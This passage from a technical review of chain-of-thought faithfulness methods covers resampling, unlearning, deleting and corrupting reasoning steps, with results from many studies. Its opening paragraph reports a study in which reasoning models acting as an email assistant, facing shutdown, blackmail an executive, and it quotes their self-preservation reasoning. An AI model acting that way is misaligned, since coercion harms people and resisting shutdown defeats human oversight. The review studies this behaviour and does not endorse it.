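Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and had another model sort the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan were more important. Scores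 on the earlier measure were fairly similar for every kind of sentence, so it could not have distinguished planning sentences from those about self-preservation.

The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because the outcomes were almost the same even when no self-preservation sentence appeared anywhere. The result for plans is harder to interpret, because the method keeps only continuations in which the plan never returned. A run that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever turned the model away from it. Some of the measured importance may therefore come from selecting those runs rather than from removing the sentence.

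### Text the model would not have written

The same paper compares on-policy sentences, which the model might itself have written at a given point, with off-policy sentences, which it would not have written there. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, for example by raising a doubt or an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in another context. For the on-policy version, they sampled continuations at that point and picked a sentence with the desired meaning.

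The off-policy sentences mostly had effects close to zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. Off-policy sentences left the next stretch of reasoning unchanged 24.5% to 27.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for on-policy ones. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute this to error correction triggered by unfamiliar text, which the model ignores or overwrites as "not me" or "not relevant".

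This pattern only partly held in mathematics. On-policy insertions left the next stretch of reasoning unchanged 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, although on-policy sentences still had the highest average score for local effect. These experiments tested insertion, but they also bear on deletion, because a chain with a step missing or replaced by dots is, like a handwritten insertion, text the model would not have written. If such an edit has no effect, the model may have compensated for the missing step.

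Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. As with the simpler edits, the model can still work out a missing value internally, without writing anything that a similarity check could catch.

### Unlearning the step's content

Tutek and colleagues object to all edits of the written chain because erasing a step from the text does not erase the information from the model. They change the model's weights instead. The model first writes a chain, which they split into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less probable. They target only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because otherwise the model tended to lose the ability to write reasoning at all. They also change only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier research suggests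 that models store facts. The altered model then answers the question without a chain of thought.

Three checks show whether the training removed the sentence without changing much else. Efficacy is the percentage by which the sentence's probability fell. Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that still get the same answer. The third is the score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which measures general performance. Across four models and four datasets, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%, so the training only partly removed the sentences. Average specificity ranged from 95% to 99.5%, and MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

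The method gives two scores. FF-HARD applies to a whole chain and is 1 if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. FF-SOFT applies to a single step i and is the fall in the probability of the original answer y:

FF-SOFT(i) = p(y | original model) − p(y | model after unlearning step i)

A negative score means that unlearning the step made the original answer more likely.

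Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues compared this with a version of Lanham and colleagues' added-mistakes test, and unlearning changed a larger share of answers in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and added mistakes changed 16.2%. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, unlearning changed 22.2% and added mistakes changed 49.7%.

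When the answer changed, the model's new reasoning usually supported a different answer too, in 67% to 94% of the cases that GPT-4o mini judged, so the training had altered more than the final choice. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with FF-SOFT, which made them a poor guide to which steps mattered.

Tutek and colleagues treat FF-HARD as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer doesn't change, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the written reasoning may have been unfaithful. A changed answer is stronger evidence if the checks on specificity and general performance are passed. Even then, a chain with more steps has more chances to score 1.

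Unlike the others, this test measures whether the knowledge expressed in the chain also matters when the model answers without writing one. The altered model has no written chain to use, so the result is evidence about faithfulness but can't show that the answer relied on the text. To make the comparison reasonable, Tutek and colleagues include only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, which excludes the cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer. They also avoid arithmetic, because facts are easier to unlearn. The method would be of little use for the button problem, where the model would have to forget how to add 42 and 14.

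### Deleting reasoning from earlier turns

When a model works as an agent, it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, often over several exchanges with the user. Services that pass such a session from one provider to another may strip out the earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues measured what this costs, using up to 794 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling benchmark. They tested eight open models under three conditions, three times each:

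- The model kept all its earlier reasoning.
- It lost the reasoning from every earlier turn.
- It lost the reasoning from the first 40% of turns.

The actions, their results and the current turn's reasoning always stayed in the history. An automatic checker, which was not given the condition, scored each session as a success or failure.

| Model | Success with all reasoning kept (%) | All earlier reasoning deleted (%) | First 40% of turns deleted (%) | Effect of deleting all (points) |
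|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 14.7 | +51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | +16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.8 | +1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 39.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | −3.9 |

The effects ranged from −3.9 to +51.3 points, where a positive effect means that deletion did harm. The three models with 32 billion parameters covered nearly the whole range. Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to deletion is specific to the model version, though it also depended on the task. Baichuan lost 64.7 points on basic tasks but only 7.8 on tasks missing a needed function. The gain for R1-Distill-14B is real but small in practical terms, since the model failed at least 95% of the time in every condition.

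Deleting more reasoning does not always do more harm. GLM-Z1-32B did worse with the first 40% of its reasoning deleted than with all of it deleted. R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical call in 16.8% of sessions with its reasoning intact, 22.7% with all earlier reasoning deleted, and 66.4% with the first 40% deleted. A history with reasoning in only some turns may disrupt a model more than a history with none.

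Qwen3-8B's tool calls suggest that it relied on its earlier reasoning, although its success rates alone suggest that the reasoning was useless. In one task it succeeded both with and without that reasoning, but it needed 6 calls with it and 410 without it, when it had to reconstruct the same plan. If the model had not been using the earlier reasoning, removing it should have changed the amount of work very little. Instead, the model had to recompute what the deleted text had supplied. The success rate did not reflect this extra work because the model had enough calls available to complete it.

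The 410 calls come from a single task, and in another the model needed only one extra call. Two runs of the same task also differ by chance, so the comparison would be stronger if it showed how much the number of calls varies when nothing is deleted. The contents of the calls matter too, because repeating one failed call hundreds of times, as R1-Distill-14B did, is not recomputation. Qwen3-32B's success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5% whether it lost none, some or all of its earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues don't compare the calls, so their results leave open whether this model reconstructed the reasoning or never needed it.

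### Planning a deletion and checking that it worked

Several choices can change the result enough that a tester should fix them before looking at any answers:

- **Which problems to include.** Nikankin and colleagues kept only those that the model solved with a chain but failed at least four times out of five without one. This makes reliance easier to detect, but the results then say nothing about easier problems.
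- **How far the deletion extends.** It may cover one sentence, every restatement of its content, or also the numbers from which the model could recover it.
- **What goes in the gap.** Nothing, filler, a visible mark and newly sampled text can each give a different result.
- **How the model may respond.** With free continuation, the tester also needs a limit on tokens or tool calls, since a generous limit can hide recomputation.
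- **How to count a change.** *Faithful or Just Plausible?* counts right answers that become wrong separately from wrong answers that become right, because the two can cancel out in an accuracy figure.
- **How many runs to make.** An earlier test of GLM-Z1-32B on 40 tasks suggested that deletion cost it 10 points. With all 794 tasks, the estimate was 1.3 points, and zero was within the margin of error.

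The surviving text and the continuation show whether a deletion has removed the step's content. In the button problem, the deletion has failed if a later line still reads "half of 56" or if the model writes the total again before it answers. If the continuation is much longer than usual or makes many more tool calls, the model may have recomputed the deleted result, even if the number never reappears. With unlearning, a sentence that remains almost as probable as before suggests that the deletion failed. A deletion can also remove too much. If the model comments on the missing text, loses track of the task or starts to get unrelated questions wrong, its answer may have changed because of the disruption rather than the loss of the step.

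## Corrupting a step: the ways to do it and what each puts in

When corrupting a step changes the model's answer, the interpretation depends on what the researcher inserted and how much of the original chain remains to contradict it. The table shows five kinds of corruption applied to the button problem, where the model reasons that 14 × 3 = 42, 42 + 14 = 56, and half of 56 is 28.

| Kind of corruption | Planted text | Answer it implies |
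|---|---|---|
| Changed digit | 42 + 14 = 54 | 27 |
| Swapped operator | 42 − 14 = 28 | 14 |
| Antonym | Another friend *gives* him half of what he has | 84 |
| Mistake written by another model | After the gift, Mark has 42 buttons | 21 |
| Text from a different problem | A train leaves at noon and travels 120 miles | None |

Two of these would make poor tests. The swapped operator leads to 28, which is also the original answer, so a model that answers 28 may have corrected the error or just copied it. The forgotten 14 leads to 21, which a model might also answer if the line were missing. A researcher can easily avoid both problems by working out the implied answer first and checking that nothing else would lead the model to give it.

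Changed digits are the easiest errors to produce automatically. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". For reasoning without numbers, it reversed a rule, so that "Every wumpus is a zumpus" became "No wumpus is a zumpus". Such a reversal may remove the reason for one conclusion without supplying a reason for another, which leaves the implied answer unclear. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) swapped operators and columns in queries over tables, which avoids this problem because running the altered query gives a definite result.

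A mistake written by another model fits the surrounding reasoning better, but someone has to check that it is a mistake. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, instructed a model to play an "evil mathematician" and write one plausible but wrong next step. In their example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The supposedly wrong step states that the new number is 500 plus the original, and also 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true (the original number is 64), so a model that continued from this step to the right answer would have had no mistake to correct. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a similar problem, as it was unclear whether nearly a third of the mistakes they planted could change the answer.

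Text from a different problem can be obviously out of place or almost indistinguishable from the model's own reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied an agent that had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The agent was told in announcements which file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history. Reasoning borrowed from an unrelated episode did not give the benefit that the agent's own reasoning did. But when the borrowed reasoning came from a history that differed in only one lock value, the agent acted on it, even when it contradicted the agent's own history.

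### How large and how visible the error is

A planted error that looks out of place tests how a model reacts to strange text as well as whether it uses the step. Ye and colleagues therefore discarded an edit if it changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text much less probable for the model, as measured by perplexity. The corrupted text's perplexity could be at most 1.5 times the original's for arithmetic and 3.5 times for their other tasks. A model may still detect a well-matched error, although Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models detect such changes with only very modest accuracy.

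The size of a planted error matters separately from its wording. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, replaced numbers only with others of the same length and kept the first digit of multi-digit numbers. The total of 56 buttons could then become any other number from 50 to 59, which is close enough to be believable. But 57 would still be a bad choice, because the next step would give Mark 28.5 buttons, and the model could notice the error from that impossible result rather than from the planted step.

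### What happens to the later steps

The same planted total of 54 can lead to quite different tests, depending on what the researcher does with the rest of the chain.

| Later steps | Reasoning the model receives | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 54; half of 56 is 28 | Copy 28 from the last line |
| Cut, with a forced answer | 14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 54 | Halve 54 without writing anything |
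| Cut and regenerated | 14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 54 | Write "half of 54 is 27", or go back and correct the sum |
| Rewritten to match | 14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 54; half of 54 is 27 | Copy 27 from the last line |

If the later steps stay, they still contain the right total and the right answer, so the model can answer 28 without using the corrupted line. If it does, the total may still have influenced the answer, because in the original run the model may have read 56 from that line to write the halving step. Keeping the later steps tests only whether the answer draws on the corrupted step directly, once the text that step helped to produce is already there.

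Changing a lock value in the finished reasoning of Mouseli and Moayedi's agent barely affected its action when the later conclusions or plan stayed in place. Borrowed reasoning in which every sentence agreed with the false value did steer the agent. Someone who had tried only the first edit might have decided that the agent ignored its reasoning.

Rewriting the later steps to match the corrupted one removes the contradiction, but the model can then give the implied answer by copying the final line, so that answer is little evidence that it relied on the corrupted step. It is usually better to cut the later steps and either have the model answer immediately or let it regenerate them.

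### Checking for the predicted wrong answer

Follow-through is stronger evidence of reliance than a change of answer alone, but only if the model would hardly ever give the implied answer otherwise. On a true-or-false question it adds nothing, because any change of answer is a change to the implied one. If the implied answer is an eight-digit number, it is practically impossible for the model to match it by accident.

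Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication on pairs of four-digit numbers, writing out every digit and carry. They then replaced one number in its working, cut everything after it, and let the model finish. They compared the result with the product that a correct calculation would reach from the altered number.

In one case the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The ones digit gives 3 × 7 = 21, so it wrote 1 and carried 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4. The tens digit then gives 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 63 + 2 = 65, and the model wrote 59,471, which follows from the changed carry, instead of the correct 59,451.

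This happened as predicted for 7,383 of 9,999 edits, or 74%. The 2,616 failures had different causes:

- In 1,291 cases the model took a shortcut. When it was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, for instance, a false carry changed the next digit it wrote, but it still gave the correct product, apparently by copying 7,967.
- In 767 cases it made a mistake when adding up the partial products.
- In 496 cases a partial product conflicted with the digits it had just worked out.
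- The other 62 were copying errors and miscellaneous failures.

The shortcuts are good evidence that the model wrote digits it did not use, but the addition mistakes are not, because a model can use a planted number and then add incorrectly. The 26% failure rate is therefore not the share of steps the model did not rely on. The 74% may also somewhat overstate the model's reliance, since the numbers that could be replaced included the stated final product, which the model only had to copy. The model had also learned this one written procedure from training examples, so it may follow its working more closely than a general-purpose model would.

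Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, applied the same idea to 25 models. The models tracked four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and wrote the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one, let the model continue, and sorted the results into four outcomes: the answer followed the edit, the model repaired the edit, the model gave some other wrong answer, or the output was invalid. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters followed 16% to 18% of the edits, and those with 14 billion followed 97% to 100%. No model repaired more than 6% of the edits.

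The small models score low partly because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry a false arrangement forward either. When Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, the instruction-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18% to 44%. Studies that report a follow-through rate should therefore also report the model's success rate on the same steps when they are unaltered.

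### Answers that match the reasoning but do not follow it

Somov and colleagues extended the test to the forms and checklists that some AI applications have a model fill in before it decides. They tested twelve models on four tasks: grading chemistry answers with a true-or-false rubric, checking claims with a list of yes-or-no questions, checking statements against a table with a query, and predicting what a short program returns by tracing its variables. In each task, a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer.

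For example, a function might add 1 to its input and return double the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the answer is 8. If the researcher changes the trace to y = 7, the answer should become 14.

The team measured how often the model's original answer matched its own structure, how often its new answer matched the edited structure, and how often both happened on the same problem. The table gives results for the three largest models on two of the tasks.

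| Model | Task | Original answer matches (%) | New answer follows the edit (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chemistry rubric | 85 | 86 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chemistry rubric | 70 | 77 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | Chemistry rubric | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | Program trace | 66 | 27 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Program trace | 60 | 47 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | Program trace | 74 | 17 | 16 |

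On program traces, Qwen3-235B's answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but it agreed both before and after the edit in only 16%. So in 58% of cases, the answer matched the original trace but did not follow the edit. A model can produce this pattern by working out both the trace and the answer from the program, which is still in its context. A model can't bypass its reasoning as easily on the rubric task, because the grade depends on adding up the items, and the large models mostly followed the edits there.

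Not following an edited trace is also arguably the right response, because the user asked what the program returns, and that is 8 regardless of the trace. The scores don't distinguish a model that stuck to 8 from one that gave some third number, though Xin's four outcomes would. Telling the models that someone might have altered the structure, and that they should trust it over the original input, raised Qwen3-8B's score for matching both times from 52% to 62% on the chemistry rubric but did not change it on claims or program traces.

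The team also inserted errors into correct structures and corrections into faulty ones. Models generally followed the errors more often than the corrections. This might mean that an answer is easier to corrupt than to correct, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections were all on problems where the model had already made a mistake, and these were probably harder.

When the model passed its structure to an external tool that computed the answer, the gap between matching and following fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in carrying out the final rule, although they attribute the program-trace result to models bypassing the trace. With the tool, however, the model only has to copy the edited structure into a request, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have used the structure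 to reach an answer itself.

### Normalized logit difference decay

Counting changed answers misses edits that make a model less sure without changing its mind. Ye and colleagues measure this with normalized logit difference decay (NLDD). A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They corrupt step k, cut everything after it, and see how far the correct answer's lead over its closest rival has shrunk. The standardized lead, or margin, is

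LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

where S is the typical spread of the model's logits, averaged over uncorrupted chains. The score is then

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 5 to 1, NLDD is 80. A score above 100 means that a wrong token now scores higher than the right one, and a negative score means that the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer. Dividing by the clean margin makes models comparable. Ye and colleagues attribute this to S, but S divides both margins and so cancels out of the score.

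They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. In Dyck-n, the model has to give the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. In PrOntoQA, it has to make deductions about invented categories such as wumpuses. GSM8K contains word problems, including the one about Mark's buttons.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
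| Dyck-n: mean NLDD | 3.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| PrOntoQA: mean NLDD | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| GSM8K: mean NLDD | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| Dyck-n: step with the largest effect | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| PrOntoQA: step with the largest effect | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| GSM8K: step with the largest effect | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, yet corrupting and cutting its written reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning was a rationalization.

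The paper calls the step with the largest average effect the reasoning horizon. It reports that this step falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and that later steps have little or even a negative effect, but the values it gives range from 63% to 100%. For two models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. These results don't support the paper's suggestion to cut the final 15% to 30% of a chain as a general rule.

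The measure also combines corruption with truncation. If the total in the button problem becomes 54 and the halving step disappears, the model may be less sure of 28 because it read a false total or because it never saw the total halved. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity in low scores: the model may not rely on step k, or the steps before it may already have been enough. A third chain, cut after the same step but not corrupted, would separate the two effects:

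LD_clean − LD_corrupt = (LD_clean − LD_cut) + (LD_cut − LD_corrupt)

Suppose the margin is 5 with the full chain, 2 with the cut chain and 1 with the cut and corrupted chain. NLDD is then 80, but 60 of those points come from the cut and 20 from the false step.

NLDD can't show follow-through either, because it measures how far the right answer leads, not which wrong answer gains. On GSM8K it uses only the answer's first token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 28 and 27 start with the same token, so NLDD could miss the change that the planted total was meant to cause.

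### How often reasoning models recover

Von Recum and colleagues tested how well models tolerate damage to their long chains of thought. They chose 600 mathematics problems that all their models could solve, along with smaller sets in science and logic. They edited each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, removed everything after the edit, and sampled eight continuations.

The seven interventions range from harmless to hostile. The table shows how often four of the models still answered math problems correctly after an intervention 10% of the way through their reasoning. The last column shows the average change in the length of QwQ-32B's reasoning across the study.

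| Intervention | R1-Distill-Llama-8B (%) | Llama-Nemotron-8B (%) | QwQ-32B (%) | EXAONE-Deep-32B (%) | Change in QwQ's length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 93.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | +8 |
| Wrong step from another model | 91.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.3 | +16 |
| False mathematical fact | 94.5 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.3 | +18 |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | 90.5 | 84.0 | 96.6 | 48.7 | +35 |
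| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 93.3 | 97.1 | 84.7 | 93.2 | +167 |
| Random characters | 94.1 | 87.7 | 98.5 | 99.6 | +6 |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | 77.9 | 80.4 | 99.1 | 99.5 | −44 |

The first row, a correct step by the outside writer who wrote the wrong steps, is the most useful control. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 93.3% after a correct step and to 91.7% after a wrong one, so most of the loss had nothing to do with the error. For the other three models, wrong steps and false facts did almost no harm compared with this control, and irrelevant text often did much more harm than false mathematics.

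Accuracy doesn't measure how much extra reasoning a model writes to recover. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened QwQ's reasoning by 167% and that of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 665%. But a longer chain isn't always a response to an error. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus added text about four times the length of its original chain whether the inserted step was wrong or correct.

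The most surprising result is that paraphrasing did harm, since it was supposed to change only the wording. In an automatic check of 100 paraphrases per subject, 92% to 98% were rated equivalent to the originals, so lost content probably explains only part of the harm. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that losing expressions of doubt contributed. About 15% of sentences in the original chains expressed doubt about earlier reasoning, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text, and the models kept the more confident style when they continued. Most models then wrote less and made more mistakes, although Llama-Nemotron-8B's reasoning more than tripled in length.

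This makes paraphrase harder to use as a control. Rewording barely affected Lanham and colleagues' older model, but in a reasoning model it can do more damage than inserting a false fact. Von Recum and colleagues reworded everything up to the point of intervention. A fairer control would reword only the step under test and keep its hesitations.

Differences in setup may explain why their recovery rates were high when Xin found that models hardly ever repair a planted error. In their experiment, the wrong step came after the model's own work, which stayed in the text, whereas Xin overwrote the only record of the boxes' state at that point. Their models could also stop and reconsider at length, while Xin's followed worked examples in a strict format, with the Qwen3 models' thinking mode switched off. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference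 matters most.

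## When corruption changes the answer and deletion does not

A model that can do without a step may still go wrong when the step is false. In the experiment that supplied the button problem, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that 11 of 13 models lost more accuracy to a planted error than to skipped steps. They gave each model a GSM8K problem with the first part of a worked solution, and asked it to finish. Each kind of edit had its own 100 randomly chosen problems, and the model also completed an unaltered partial solution to each one. Three of their edits matter here:

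- **Planted error.** A script changed the result of one equation, as in "42 + 14 = 54".
- **Skipped steps.** The solution stopped early and ended with the words "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **False claim.** The true equation stayed, followed by a sentence such as "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4".

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each edit cost. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

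| Model | Planted error | Skipped steps | False claim beside the true equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 3 | 17 |
| Ministral 8B | 29 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 0 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
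| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 18.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Planted errors lowered scores by 18.0 points on average and skipped steps by 2.2, but hardly any of the models had a loss close to 18 points from planted errors. The five at the top of the table lost between 25 and 58 points, and the other eight lost about 4 on average. The paper's abstract says planted errors cause a 50–60% loss in small models, which is true only of Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

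GPT-4o mini's reply to the button problem shows how a planted error leads to a wrong answer. Given the false total, it wrote "54 ÷ 2 = 27", then 54 − 27 = 27, without pointing out that 42 + 14 isn't 54. The tables count only right answers, so they don't show how many of the other answers that became wrong also followed the planted errors.

### What the skipped-steps condition measures

At least in the examples the paper prints, both versions in the planted-error comparison stop after the same equation and differ only in whether its result is true or false. The 18.0-point difference is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of reading a false result instead of a true one.

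The 2.2 points are harder to interpret, because in both printed examples of skipped steps, the unaltered version stops at the same place as the shortened one. One problem says that Rachel is four years older than Leah and that their ages add up to 34. Both versions of the solution stop after "34 − 4 = 30", but the shortened one then adds "Therefore, the answer is:". Ministral 3B continued the unaltered version by halving 30 and adding 4, which gave the right answer, 19. Given the shortened version, it immediately answered 17, which is half of 34. If the other problems follow the same pattern, the skipped-steps column shows the effect of prompting the model to answer immediately, not the effect of deleting a step.

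Many models did not obey that prompt. In the other printed example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find the faster of two routes and was given only the time for the first. It wrote that it needed the time for the second, divided 750 miles by 25 miles per hour, compared the two times and answered correctly. In practice, the condition let models continue freely, though it looks like a forced answer. Nine of the 13 models had exactly the same accuracy with and without the added words.

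The two conditions also used different problems, so no step was both corrupted and deleted. And some planted errors were more obvious than others. GPT-4o mini failed on a total that was wrong by 2, whereas the printed examples of successful repair involve "40 − 7 = 89", where subtracting makes the number larger. Gemini 3 Flash called that error a typo and replaced it with 33. Mistral Large said it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then wrote 33 without identifying the error. Because the errors were not equally easy to catch, comparing these replies with GPT-4o mini's is weak evidence of which model is better at checking.

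The paper marks only two of the 13 planted-error results as statistically significant, those for Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B. It also marks two of the skipped-steps results, those for the two Ministral models. It does not name the test, and the marks are puzzling. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96 correct answers to 61 is unmarked, even though the paper marks a 4-point fall under a different edit. By an ordinary comparison of two proportions, a fall of 25 points on 100 problems is far too large to be chance. The bigger models' losses of 8 points or fewer could be due to chance.

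A fairer comparison would give each model the intact, corrupted and shortened versions of the same solution, all with the same instructions. The larger models would probably still do well on the shortened version, since they can solve most GSM8K problems from the question alone. So the pattern in the table is probably real for models such as GPT-4o mini, but the experiment does not measure the effect of deletion, which the comparison requires.

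### An answer line that the model can copy

Corruption can also produce a large effect by changing a line that contains no reasoning. Many benchmark solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 28". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed that if this sentence stays in the chain, a corruption test can measure whether the model copies it.

Garcia took worked GSM8K solutions of at least four steps and divided each into thirds. A script then corrupted every step it could within one third by swapping operators, raising numbers by one and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". It left the other two thirds unchanged. The model read the whole edited solution and answered. In the button problem, corrupting the last third would turn "The answer is 28" into "The answer is 29".

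Garcia then repeated the test on solutions whose answer line had been replaced with a sentence that stated no answer. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

| Solutions | Unaltered (%) | First third corrupted (%) | Middle third corrupted (%) | Last third corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 21.0 |
| Without the answer line | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |

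With the line in place, corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points, and corrupting any other part did not lower it. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered the score by 4 points, about a nineteenth as much, and the middle third became the most sensitive. The first result alone would suggest that the model depended on its final steps and ignored the rest. Garcia describes the two conditions as a matched comparison on 300 problems, but the detailed results give the 76-point fall only for a run of 100, so the factor of 19 is less precise than it looks.

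The final answer line also protected the model against errors in the earlier steps, because a model that copies a correct line gets the right answer even if those steps are wrong. Garcia tested this by pairing both good and bad reasoning with both right and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination.

| Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% right | 40% right, 56% gave the line's answer |
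| Corrupted | 95% right | 2% right, 95% gave the line's answer |

When the answer line was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 5 points. But the reasoning had some influence. When the answer line was wrong, the model gave that wrong answer 56% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 95% of the time if the reasoning was also corrupted. Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, produced nearly the same pattern.

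In what Garcia calls the conflicting-answer test, sound reasoning is followed by a wrong answer line. This test gave the clearest example of corruption and deletion giving different results for the same line. Qwen 2.5-7B was right on 99% of problems when the answer line was missing and on none when it was wrong. The model could get the answer from the reasoning alone, but did not do so when a wrong answer followed.

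Two details weaken this example. The model often put a minus sign in front of its answers, and Garcia ignored the sign when marking them. With strict marking, its accuracy without the line falls from 99% to 32%, though its accuracy with the wrong line is still zero. Removing the line also sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96% without it in the main experiment, but between 61% and 75% in another run with three different replacement sentences. On 150 commonsense questions, deleting the final step cut the same model's accuracy from 82% to 35%.

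The effect is weaker in larger models. In tests using the same procedure and 100 problems per model, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong line's answer 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter version 6%, and the 32-billion version 1%. The 32-billion model also scored 100% with no answer line, and corrupting any third of those solutions lowered its score by at most 2 points. Factors other than size also matter. In a version of the test with a more insistent wrong ending, Qwen 2.5-14B gave the wrong answer 17.5% of the time and the newer Qwen3-14B 48%. Garcia tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether the largest current models ever copy a wrong line.

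The earlier paper *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) reported that changing the results at the end of a chain could lead reasoning models to ignore the correct steps that came before.

### Three controls for corruption tests

Garcia asks anyone who corrupts reasoning to do three things before drawing conclusions about which steps matter:

1. **Test the model on the question alone.** If it does about as well without any reasoning, its resistance to corruption says nothing about whether it uses the reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 6% on the GSM8K questions alone, so it passed this check.
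2. **Record where the solution states the answer.** If every solution ends with the same kind of answer line, sensitivity at the end may only reflect copying.
3. **Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.** A test at one position can't show whether the model is sensitive to reasoning or to the place where the answer appears.

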